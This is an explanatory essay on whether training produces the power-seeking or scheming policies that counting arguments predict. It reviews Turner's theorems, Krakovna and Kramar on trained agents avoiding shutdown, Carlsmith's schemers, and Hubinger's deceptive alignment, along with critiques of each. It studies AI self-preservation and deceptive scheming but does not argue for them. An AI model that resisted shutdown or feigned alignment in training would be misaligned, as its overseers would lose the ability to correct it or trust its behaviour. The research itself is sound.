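# Can gradient descent find the flexible policies that counting arguments favour?

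## Policies, goals and the difference between representing a function and learning it

Most of the goals an AI system could have may call for the same kind of flexible behaviour, and much of the worry about advanced AI depends on whether it follows that training will produce that behaviour. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals call for the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the thesis in this form in 2012, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan for it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee still has a reason to stay in working order. Extra resources would also help it, as they would with almost any other errand.

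Making a prediction about real systems then requires a counting argument. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety*, from the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the general form. If a space of possibilities contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. This inference is safe for a lottery machine because every ball has the same chance of being drawn. Training an AI system is a different sort of process, and researchers disagree about how much one can infer from a count of the possibilities about the system that training produces.

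### Policies and rewards

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A thermostat's simple policy is to turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off otherwise. A chess program's policy takes a board position and returns a move. Mathematically, a policy is a function, and it is called a "policy map" when described as one.

A reward function assigns a numerical score to states or outcomes. This literature uses reward functions in two ways that are easily confused. Engineers use them to train agents, while theorists use them to describe goals, so that wanting coffee means acting in whatever way scores highest on a function that gives points for coffee. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use them in the theorists' way in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study optimal policies, meaning policies that no other policy outscores, and leave learned policies to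 future work. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that reward during training changes the agent's network, and so changes how it behaves in new situations, but does not ensure that the agent will pursue reward in those situations.

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. The agent acts, the reward function scores the results, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. Supervised learning, the other common method, trains a system on examples paired with the right answers. Large language models usually go through both, starting with a long stage of predicting text and continuing with further rounds of refinement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the first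 stage.

### Networks, weights and gradient descent

In nearly all of these systems, the policy is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A popular choice is the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The adjustable numbers are called weights, a term that here includes the constants. Changing the weights changes the function that the network computes.

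Training usually starts from random weights. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) defines a loss function as a measure of how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. For every weight, the algorithm calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Each step depends on the slope of the loss at the current weights, so any far better setting elsewhere has no influence on the next step unless the loss happens to slope down towards it.

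### Two senses of "flexible"

In one sense, a policy is flexible when it keeps many outcomes within reach. A driver who fills the tank and parks beside a motorway junction is flexible in this sense, wherever they end up going. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so a person gains power by acquiring money and loses it by being tied up. They call one action more power-seeking than another when it leads to states where the agent has more power.

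A policy is flexible in another sense when somebody can redirect it to many different goals with little change. A navigation program is flexible in this sense because it accepts any address. It has no tendency to keep options open, since it will guide a car to a motorway junction or down a dead-end lane equally well. A machine that can only drive to the junction and wait there does keep options open, but nobody can redirect it to another goal.

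Turner and Tadepalli's term "retargetable" fits the navigation program, though they apply it to whole decision procedures, including training processes. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if moving the reward to a new outcome leads the procedure to produce that outcome instead. They illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with a key in the first room and a sword some rooms further on. If a training algorithm explores well enough to find both, making the key worth more may produce an agent that stays in the first room, while swapping the two rewards produces one that leaves to fetch the sword. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to produce agents that leave the first room, so no change of reward will make one fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable. They treat retargetability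 as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces, so a very retargetable process can still produce agents that can each do only one thing.

Neither kind of flexibility determines how complicated a policy is as a function. A function is convoluted if its output changes often and irregularly as its input changes, so that its output for one input is a poor guide to its output for nearby inputs. "Stay close to the junction" keeps options open and is far from convoluted, but a policy that could serve any goal may need a lot of machinery that its present goal never uses. The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls this full flexibility "expensive" in a passage that Belrose and Pope quote in their essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Being expensive is different from being convoluted, and whether flexible policies tend to be either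 is disputed.

### What exists, what a network can represent, what training reaches

Suppose a controller uses seven sensors, each on or off, to decide whether to open a valve or leave it shut. The sensors can show 2⁷ = 128 different readings. A policy is a function that maps each reading to open or shut, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible policies, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

A given network can represent some of these functions, meaning that for each one, some setting of its weights computes it. The range of functions a network can represent is its expressivity. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied this case using a network with seven yes/no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. It has roughly 2,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards, and they checked that it can express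 almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions. With many more inputs, a network of about this size can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible functions. Thirty yes/no inputs allow more than a billion readings and therefore more than 2 to the power of a billion functions, while a few thousand weights stored at ordinary precision have at most roughly 2 to the power of a hundred thousand settings.

The smallest set contains the reachable functions, which are those that gradient-based training finds from ordinary starting weights with realistic data and compute. Whether a function is reachable depends on the learning method as well as the function. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) discusses functions that SGD cannot learn in any reasonable time from random starting weights. SGD can learn them from suitably prepared starting weights, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook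 method for solving linear equations, recovers them from clean examples without a network.

The functions in question are parities. A parity policy opens the valve when an odd number of sensors are on. A policy that opens the valve when the first sensor is on is just as short to state, and both policies open it for exactly 64 of the 128 readings. They differ in how they respond when a single sensor flips. The first-sensor policy keeps its answer in six cases out of seven, while parity changes its answer every time. (A policy picked at random from the 2¹²⁸ would change its answer about half the time.) Predicting parity by copying the answer for the most similar other reading would therefore fail every time. Parity's output changes as often as possible, but it does so in a regular pattern, so parity is not convoluted in the full sense.

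Representing parity is easy, and one can write the weights down by hand. Let *s* be the number of sensors that are on. One ReLU unit returns *s*, and six more return max(0, *s* − 1), max(0, *s* − 2) and so on up to max(0, *s* − 6). The output unit then computes

*s* − 2 max(0, *s* − 1) + 2 max(0, *s* − 2) − … + 2 max(0, *s* − 6),

which is 0 when no sensor is on, 1 for one sensor, 0 for two, 1 for three, and continues to zigzag up to seven. Seven hidden units do the whole job.

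Learning theorists mostly study a harder version, in which only some of the inputs count and the learner must work out which. For the valve there are 128 such functions, one for each subset of the seven sensors. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, note that a network with one hidden layer can represent any of these functions if the layer is about one and a half times as wide as the input. Their own networks had a layer ten times as wide as the input, and training still made no progress once there were around 30 inputs. *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) similarly reports that compact deep networks can compute parity, but gradient descent does not find these solutions in practice.

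### Many functions fit the same data

In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Jeremy Bernstein divided the puzzle of machine learning into separate questions: whether a network that fits the training data exists, whether one can find it, and whether it does well on unseen data. The last question involves more than the three sets cover, because training data rarely determine a single function.

Suppose the valve controller trains on 64 of the 128 readings and gets them all right. The other 64 answers are still free, so 2⁶⁴ functions, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, fit the data perfectly. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, use this case to ask why networks end up with so few of the functions that fit. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some of those functions over others. A preference for functions with short descriptions, or with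 smooth and regular behaviour, is a simplicity bias. The sensor example suggests that these two kinds of simplicity can conflict, since parity has a short description but is not at all smooth.

A counting argument also depends on whether it counts functions or weight settings. Gradient descent moves through settings of the weights, and many settings can compute the same function. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the link from settings to functions the parameter-function map. If one function corresponds to a far larger region of weight space than another, the two counts will lead to very different conclusions about what is typical.

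Training can also leave a model's goal undetermined. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins in a training environment where coins are the only round gold things. The goals "get gold coins" and "get round gold things" then earn identical rewards, so training can't separate them. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, make the more general point that settings of a network's weights with equally low loss can solve a problem in different ways and behave differently outside the training data. Carlsmith worries most about schemers, models that behave well in training because doing so serves some later goal of their own. Almost any long-term goal, from paperclips to happiness, could motivate a schemer, which is why counting schemers looks so alarming.

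### Three positions

The first position is that counting arguments carry over to trained systems. On this view, most goals favour keeping options open and most goals that fit the training data are unintended, so a capable agent will probably seek power unless something in its training prevents it. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue under simplifying assumptions that the reasoning extends to trained agents. Carlsmith gives most weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, in which the many ways a model could become a schemer make scheming a serious possibility.

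According to position two, a network can have the capacity to represent a policy that no realistic training run would find. Learning theorists such as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support this view, but they were writing about parity and related functions. Anyone who extends the point to flexible policies has to show that those policies are hard to learn in a similar way.

According to the third position, the bias of training determines which policy emerges, regardless of how many policies of each kind exist, because training is far more likely to find some of the functions that fit the data than others. Mingard and colleagues attribute much of this bias to a preference for simple functions. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible schemers is no evidence that training will produce one.

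## Position one: most goals favour keeping options open

Position one rests on theorems about how an agent's choices change when the rewards in its environment are swapped around. Turner and his co-authors proved the earliest ones for optimal policies. Later work extended them to agents that choose badly and, under stronger assumptions, to trained agents. An example with three pieces of fruit shows the reasoning.

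### Three fruits

A robot can take a cherry, a banana or an apple, and it takes whichever it values most. Let A be the set that contains only the cherry, and let B contain the banana and the apple. The robot values the fruits at 10, 5 and 0, but nobody knows which fruit has which value. The values can be assigned in six ways, all permutations of one another. The set of all permutations of a reward function is called its orbit, so the orbit here has six members.

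| Cherry | Banana | Apple | The robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | cherry (A) |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | cherry (A) |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | banana (B) |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | banana (B) |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple (B) |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple (B) |

The robot chooses from B in four rows out of six. If the cherry wins in a row, swapping the values of the cherry and the banana gives a row in which the banana wins, and swapping the cherry with the apple gives a row in which the apple wins. Applying each swap to the two cherry rows produces four different rows, so there are at least two rows for B for each row for A. The same is true of the orbit of any other reward function over the fruits, if ties are not counted. Turner and Tadepalli draw up the same table for the video game Pac-Man, with death by ghost in place of the cherry and two ways of surviving in place of the other fruits.

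In general, A and B are sets of options, and an option may be a gamble as well as a certain outcome. B "contains *n* copies of A" when there are *n* ways of swapping outcomes in pairs such that each one turns A into some part of B and leaves the other copies of A where they are. Swapping cherry and banana turns {cherry} into {banana} and doesn't touch the apple, while swapping cherry and apple leaves the banana alone, so {banana, apple} contains two copies of {cherry}. Now let *f*(A | *u*) be the probability that an agent with reward function *u* picks something from A. If B contains *n* copies of A, and the swaps leave the agent's whole menu of options unchanged, then in every orbit

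(number of permutations with *f*(B | *u*) > *f*(A | *u*)) ≥ *n* × (number with *f*(A | *u*) > *f*(B | *u*)).

Turner and colleagues proved this for optimal agents with *n* = 1, which means that B is better for at least as many permutations as the alternative is. They conjectured that the margin would be larger for larger sets, and Turner and Tadepalli proved it. If going right offers 500 copies of what going left offers, then going right is better for at least 500 times as many permutations as going left.

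B having more options than A isn't enough for most goals to favour B. Suppose the robot can either have a cherry for certain or choose between two lucky dips, one with a 30% chance of a banana and a 70% chance of an apple, the other with the chances reversed. Neither dip is a copy of the cherry option, because relabelling the fruits can't turn a certainty into a gamble. If the fruits are worth 10, 8 and 0 in some order, the cherry is the better choice when it is worth 10, and also when it is worth 8, since the better dip is then worth only 0.7 × 10 = 7. The single option is therefore better than the pair of dips in four of the six ways to assign the values to the fruits.

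### From fruit to shutdown

Turner and colleagues apply the reasoning to Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. The model usually represents shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can enter but never leave.

When an agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, only the rewards in the states where it ends up matter. It can end up shut down or in any other state where it can remain. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those other states produces a goal that favours carrying on. When there are many such states, most permutations of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, walking into the ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while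 the other directions lead to thousands of states where the player could remain.

The 2019 paper's formal measure of power follows the same idea. It is roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best score an agent can achieve from a given state. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state in which the agent can either stay or move next door and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

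The theorems establish that most goals lead *through* option-rich states, not that any one policy is best for most goals. If the cherry is behind a left-hand door and the other two fruits are behind a right-hand door, four of the six permutations send the robot right, but each fruit is best in only two. With a thousand fruits on the right, and no two fruits equal in value, the right-hand door is best in 1,000 of every 1,001 permutations, but any particular fruit is best in only one. The robots that go right may have only their first step in common, and none of them needs to be easy to redirect.

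The shared claim that most goals favour keeping options open needs qualifying. The average-reward theorem concerns where agents end up, and Turner and colleagues note that an optimal robot may still pause in a spot where it would not stay for ever. They also construct an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. The conclusion about actions is best supported for choices the agent cannot reverse, and shutdown is usually modelled as such a choice.

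### Agents that are far from optimal

The swapping argument works even if the robot chooses badly, as long as exchanging two rewards moves its choice from one fruit to the other. A robot that always takes the fruit it values *least* also chooses from B in four of the six rows. Turner and Tadepalli show that the result holds for a long list of decision rules, including satisficing, which means choosing at random among all options that meet some threshold. A satisficer that accepts any fruit worth at least 3 favours B in the two rows where the cherry is worth 0, and is evenly split between A and B in the other four.

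The list also includes quantilisers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of options and which another researcher had proposed as a safer alternative to maximisers. It extends to any rule that uses only the expected utility of the options. Turner concluded that alignment is hard in this framework because such rules are so easy to retarget, not because agents maximise too hard.

Turner and Tadepalli's general condition, multiple retargetability, has three parts. Whenever the procedure favours A, each of *n* permutations of the reward function must make it favour B instead. The permuted reward functions must belong to the set under consideration, and the permutations must never produce the same reward function twice. Each reward function that favours A then has *n* of its own that favour B, so at least *n* times as many favour B as favour A. A robot that takes the cherry whatever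 its reward function fails the first part, however many other fruits are available.

Turner also considered agents that can't survey all their options. For such an agent, the comparison covers only what it knows how to do. The theorem still applies if the power-seeking plans the agent can find contain *n* copies of the other plans it can find. The size of the outside world then matters only to the extent that the agent can work out how to use it.

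### Goals compatible with training

An orbit contains many reward functions that no sensible training process would instil. Krakovna and Kramar therefore count only the reward functions for which a trained agent's actions are best in the states it visited during training. These form the training-compatible goal set. In their example, the game CoinRun, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so the set includes reward functions for reaching the coin and reward functions for reaching the end of the level.

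The agent then enters a new state, where one action shuts it down and others lead to places it has never been. If a compatible goal favours shutdown, we can create another goal by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent can reach and return to. Neither state occurred in training, so the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one. The new goal favours staying on, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly but can enter shutdown only once. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for nine states and 99% for ninety-nine.

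The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent gives enough weight to the future, and that it cannot get from the new state back to any state it saw in training. The proof relies heavily on this last assumption, which means that training has provided no information about anything the agent can now obtain, so the relevant rewards can be swapped freely. To get from a share of goals to a probability, Krakovna and Kramar make two further assumptions, which they state openly but do not prove. They assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, with each goal equally likely. The dispute in the third position is over whether real training resembles a random draw. This question also matters for the related argument that most goals compatible with good behaviour would produce schemers.

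### Can training be redirected?

A different route avoids assumptions about what the agent wants and treats the whole training process as the thing that chooses. Let *f*(X | *u*) now be the probability that training on reward function *u* produces a policy that brings about something in X. The probability covers everything random about training, including the starting weights. Let B contain *n* copies of A through the swaps φ₁, …, φₙ, and let U be a set of reward functions that contains every permutation of its members. Turner's training retargetability criterion is

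*f*(A | *u*) ≤ *f*(φᵢ·A | φᵢ·*u*) for every *u* in U and every *i* from 1 to *n*.

Here φᵢ·A is the copy of A inside B, and φᵢ·*u* is the reward function after the same swap. The condition requires that if training on some reward produces agents that go to A with a certain probability, training on the swapped reward produces agents that go to the copy of A in B with at least that probability. If this holds, at least *n* times as many permutations favour B as favour A, and the conclusion now applies to trained policies.

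The theorems about optimal agents require only that the outcomes in B exist, but the criterion requires training to reach them as reliably as it reaches A. Sometimes that is plausible. A simulated walker that learns to run right when rewarded for it will probably learn to run left just as well. Turner also described a case in which the symmetry breaks. An agent has a trillion actions, two of which lead to one destination, while the rest divide evenly between two others. If each training run tries a hundred actions at random, only about one run in five billion would find either of the two rare actions, so rewarding that destination would almost never produce an agent that goes there. With unlimited training the agent would eventually find it, and the theorem for optimal agents would apply again.

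An example invented for this report illustrates how reliable training has to be. Let A contain one easy outcome and B two hard ones. Each of the three possible goals rewards a single outcome. If the easy outcome is rewarded, training always produces an agent that goes there. If a hard outcome is rewarded, training succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise the agent goes to the easy outcome.

| *p* | Goals for which B is likelier | Goals for which A is likelier | Chance of ending in B if the goal is random |
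|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 27% |

At *p* = 0.9 the criterion is not met, because training reaches the easy outcome with probability 1 but its hard counterparts with probability only 0.9. Two of the three goals still favour B, so the criterion is sufficient for the conclusion but not necessary. Turner and Tadepalli's broader condition, which requires only that each swap reverse the preference, holds whenever *p* is above 0.5. Below 0.5 all three goals favour A, even though an optimal agent would go to B for two of them.

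In the row for *p* = 0.6, B is the likelier result for most goals, yet a trained agent with a randomly chosen goal is more likely to end up in A. Both can be true because the theorems count the goals for which B is likelier, not the overall probability of B. With *n* hard outcomes, the chance of ending in B is *np*/(*n* + 1), so adding more of them never raises it above *p*. If training finds hard outcomes 1% of the time, even a million of them give a chance of only about 1%.

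Whether *p* is small for the policies that matter is a question for learning theory. Much also depends on what an agent does when training fails. The example assumes that it falls back on A, as a poor player of *Montezuma's Revenge* stays in the first room. But if A is shutdown and B is everything else, an agent that has learned nothing useful may keep running and so stay in B. Passive survival may therefore be easy while effective resistance to shutdown is hard, so the two need separate values of *p*.

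Turner thought the criterion could be tested. Researchers cannot try every reward function, but they can move rewards around in simulated environments and measure how often the trained agents follow them.

### Do permutations tell us about actual agents?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Facts about permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values gives someone who prefers robbery, but a slightly different upbringing would not have produced that person. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but it does not make Thorstad more likely to commit a crime.

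Turner and colleagues conceded part of this in their original paper. They count every permutation once when they say "most", but they noted that some permutations are more likely to be specified than others because designers usually try to write good reward functions. They replied that a reward function without bad incentives may still be hard to find. Turner later added that, before looking at the details, designers are more likely to have made a mistake when there are more ways to make one. This argument works only if mistakes scatter widely across the permutations, and ordinary mistakes probably don't. A designer who misjudges a reward function usually ends up with a similar one rather than one that swaps the best and worst outcomes.

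The objection is weaker in Krakovna and Kramar's setting, which swaps rewards only between states that the training data give no information about. Rewards swapped in this way fit the data equally well. Thorstad's case is therefore strongest for outcomes that resemble those in training, and it weakens as deployment differs more from training. Thorstad expects that difference to shrink as developers train systems on a broader range of material.

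In another objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave, and in each state it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most goals favour going in. If we accept this, the danger is easy to remedy by building a Dreamland and telling the agents about it. But if an intelligent agent would regard all those states as much the same, and treat Dreamland like ordinary shutdown, then representing shutdown as one state and the rest of the world as many was never good evidence about what agents would do.

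A defender can answer that Dreamland's states differ in ways that would matter for hardly any real goal, whereas states of the outside world differ in ways that would matter for many. That seems right, and it restores the expectation that agents will avoid shutdown. But it relies on a view about which differences trained agents care about, and the theorems were meant to do without one. Turner listed a related limitation, that the results don't account for how people express reward functions in practice. A reward function written by an engineer usually depends on a few features of the world, and many of its permutations would look like arbitrary lists of scores.

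Thorstad also points out that an agent can avoid shutdown without doing harm. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but don't prove it. An agent can want to keep its options open, as people do, without wanting this enough to disempower humanity.

### How strong is the convergence?

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what Sia would probably do if rational. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to choose either, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, Sia is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's examples the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%, which are too close to predict Sia's choice with much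 confidence.

When Sia makes a series of choices, she has an added bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize each day or wait for the next, and the game ends once she takes one. If she settles on a plan and sticks to it, she will very probably wait on day one, because only one plan has her take the first prize and all the others begin with waiting. Gallow accepts this result, which is close to the fruit result. Gallow also finds that Sia tends to preserve her present desires in many simple cases, but has no general tendency to seek resources, technology or survival.

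Gallow and Turner reach different conclusions partly because they count different things as outcomes. Gallow lets Sia care about how she reaches a final state as well as the state itself. If she wants to calculate digits of π, she may not want to take time off to acquire more computers. If she wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible, improving her own mind first would only delay her. A means can therefore be useful for most goals without being worth the effort of acquiring it for most of them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, for example, but it doesn't follow that Gallow will try to become one.

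Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to both philosophers and takes a position between theirs and Turner's. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one option allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival and free information usually fit this pattern too, under some idealising assumptions.

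In real choices, one option rarely gives an agent more of every kind of power, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all options in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the others prefers the second position, where its chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which position is more powerful depends on what goals the agents tend to have.

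The ambiguity shrinks as power becomes more complete. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have no reason to want a different position, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to seek it. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power, and much less so in a world where many parties limit each other's power and seeking more means giving up other good things. Even complete power for one agent need not mean less for another. For example, if each person in a group of friends would go along with anyone's choice of pizza, they all have complete power over the order.

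Tarsney's agents choose the best strategy in a decision tree, which assumes they can already carry out every available strategy. That is a substantial assumption for a trained system. Near-absolute power would attract almost any goal-directed system that knew how to get it, but this doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a system with that knowledge. Tarsney also doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

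### Turner's change of view

Before these papers appeared, a critic had urged Turner to stop reasoning from optimal policies, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would take unlimited computation to find. The critic compared optimal policies in simple models to a cheat sheet, which gives the same answers as skill in easy cases but is not skill. The goals that networks learn might also be distributed quite differently from the reward functions in an orbit. For instance, gradient descent might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan.

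Turner replied at the time that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start, as when a physicist treats a cow as a sphere. Turner also argued that the theorems could at least show what a very capable agent would *not* do, since it would not overlook a better plan that people can already see. Turner later withdrew this defence, saying that the critic had been right about optimal policies and that ignoring the point had been a serious error that made the work much less useful.

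Turner still accepts the theorems, but now thinks they are informative about utility functions that an agent represents internally and uses to plan over its own model of the world. On that reading, the theorems become relevant once training has produced a planner with its own goals, and we should count the goals such a planner might have, not the reward functions in the orbit of the training reward.

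## Position one, continued: most goals that fit the training data are unintended

Carlsmith's argument about schemers concerns a planner of this kind, a model that understands it is in training and earns high reward because it is pursuing some goal. Carlsmith asks what that goal is likely to be.

### The strict counting argument

Carlsmith sorts the models that earn high reward into four kinds. In the table below, training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects during an episode, the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit.

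| Kind of model | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in this episode |
| Misgeneralised model | Something else that nearly always leads it to gold coins in training, such as round gold things |
| Reward seeker | Reward in this episode, for its own sake |
| Schemer | Almost anything that lies beyond the episode |

The strict counting argument then has four steps:

1. Models that earn high reward without scheming need fairly specific goals.
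2. Schemers can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. So there are "more" schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect SGD to select a schemer.

Step 1 is most convincing for saints and reward seekers, because the training setup fixes their goals almost completely. But many goals could lead a misgeneralised model to pursue gold coins, so the argument works only if these are few compared with the goals that could motivate a schemer.

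Step 2 assumes that scheming works. A model that wants paperclips next year has a reason to collect coins now only if collecting them will bring it paperclips later. In the usual account, good behaviour stops training from altering the model's goal, so the model can act on that goal after deployment. If training alters the goal anyway, most of these goals give a model no reason to scheme.

The word "more" in step 3 is also imprecise. The space of goals may be infinite, in which case we need a measure (a rule that assigns sizes to regions of the space) instead of a count. The number of weight settings is finite, so we could in principle count them.

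Counting arguments often go wrong by ignoring selection. For example, most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but factories routinely build cars. The strict argument includes some selection, since it covers only models that earn high reward. Step 4 assumes that further selection does not favour non-schemers.

### Why Carlsmith prefers a hazier version

Carlsmith does not rely on the strict argument, because it is unclear what would justify step 4. One possible justification is that SGD is equally likely to produce each individual model that earns high reward, but this is probably a poor approximation, because schemers and saints differ in ways that may matter to SGD.

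Not knowing which models SGD favours may not justify treating them all as equally likely. Carlsmith illustrates this with a man called Bob, who is going out to eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. If we spread our probability evenly over restaurants, Bob has an 83% chance of eating Chinese food. If we spread it evenly over cuisines, the chance is 33%. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, in which case the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Similarly, SGD may favour one whole class of models over another.

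Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection could overcome a large ratio. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps would then cancel the ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. Carlsmith made up the ratio, and the example works only if SGD favours non-schemers over schemers. If both earn exactly the same reward, the steps may not separate them at all. Carlsmith thinks SGD may well favour non-schemers, since a schemer does extra reasoning that a saint doesn't need.

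The "hazy" argument is more modest. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a good account of why training would avoid schemers, we should take the possibility seriously. The number of goals still matters, but only as a reason to consider scheming in the first place. Carlsmith gives almost no weight to the idea that a model might behave well in training to get pay rises for the staff who built it, because only one odd goal would lead to this. But doubling the number of schemer-like goals would not double the probability of scheming.

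The hazy argument is the version that Carlsmith finds persuasive, despite calling it unprincipled and worrying that scheming may seem plausible partly because people in the field talk about it so much.

### Counting ways to specify a model

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave an influential version of the argument in the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Hubinger compares three kinds of well-behaved model to Jesus Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal. Christ wants exactly what God wants because he is built the same way. Luther wants to follow the Bible, so he needs something that points to it. Pascal behaves well because he expects to gain by it, whatever he ultimately wants. There is essentially one way to be a Christ, several ways to be a Luther (because there are different ways to point to the Bible), and even more ways to be a Pascal.

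Hubinger offers this as a first attempt to measure simplicity. A kind of model is simpler if it takes fewer bits to pick out from all possible models, and a kind with many members is easier to find. Carlsmith explains that Hubinger measures an algorithm's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write it. The talk is therefore about ways of specifying a model, which can differ even if the resulting models behave identically.

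Another safety researcher, Mark Xu, counts the goals within a single model. He argues that any powerful model will pursue many goals, most of them as means to something else. He infers that most models pursuing any given goal, including the one their designers intended, pursue it only as a means.

The concern reached a wider public in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, summarises the book's thesis as the claim that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI would aim at something other than what it was trained for "because there are many ways to perform well in training."

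A LessWrong reviewer thought this answer would also rule out much that deep learning already does. The reviewer pointed to CoinRun, where trained agents learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training episodes produced agents that went for it, even though astronomically many strange policies would also have fitted those episodes.

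### The same reasoning predicts that networks always overfit

Belrose and Pope had made this objection in general form in February 2024. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they use the structure of Carlsmith's strict argument to reach a conclusion known to be false. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on data it has not seen, whereas a network that overfits, or fits the training data but fails elsewhere, can give any answers on new data. By that reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalise, so other things being equal we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

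Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000² = 100,000,000 pairs of numbers, and their sums run from 0 to 19,998, which gives 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions from pairs to answers is therefore

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828.

In the experiment they cite, the network trained on 992 problems. Fixing those answers leaves the other 99,999,008 free, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is

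19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

A function drawn at random from this set would get only about 5,000 of the unseen problems right. Belrose and Pope report that the share of functions scoring above 50% on unseen problems is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. It must be smaller than one in 10^184,000,000, because a random function has a 19,999^(−*N*/2) chance of getting every problem right in any particular half of the *N* unseen problems, and there are fewer than 2^*N* ways to choose that half. Trained networks nevertheless generalise on this task.

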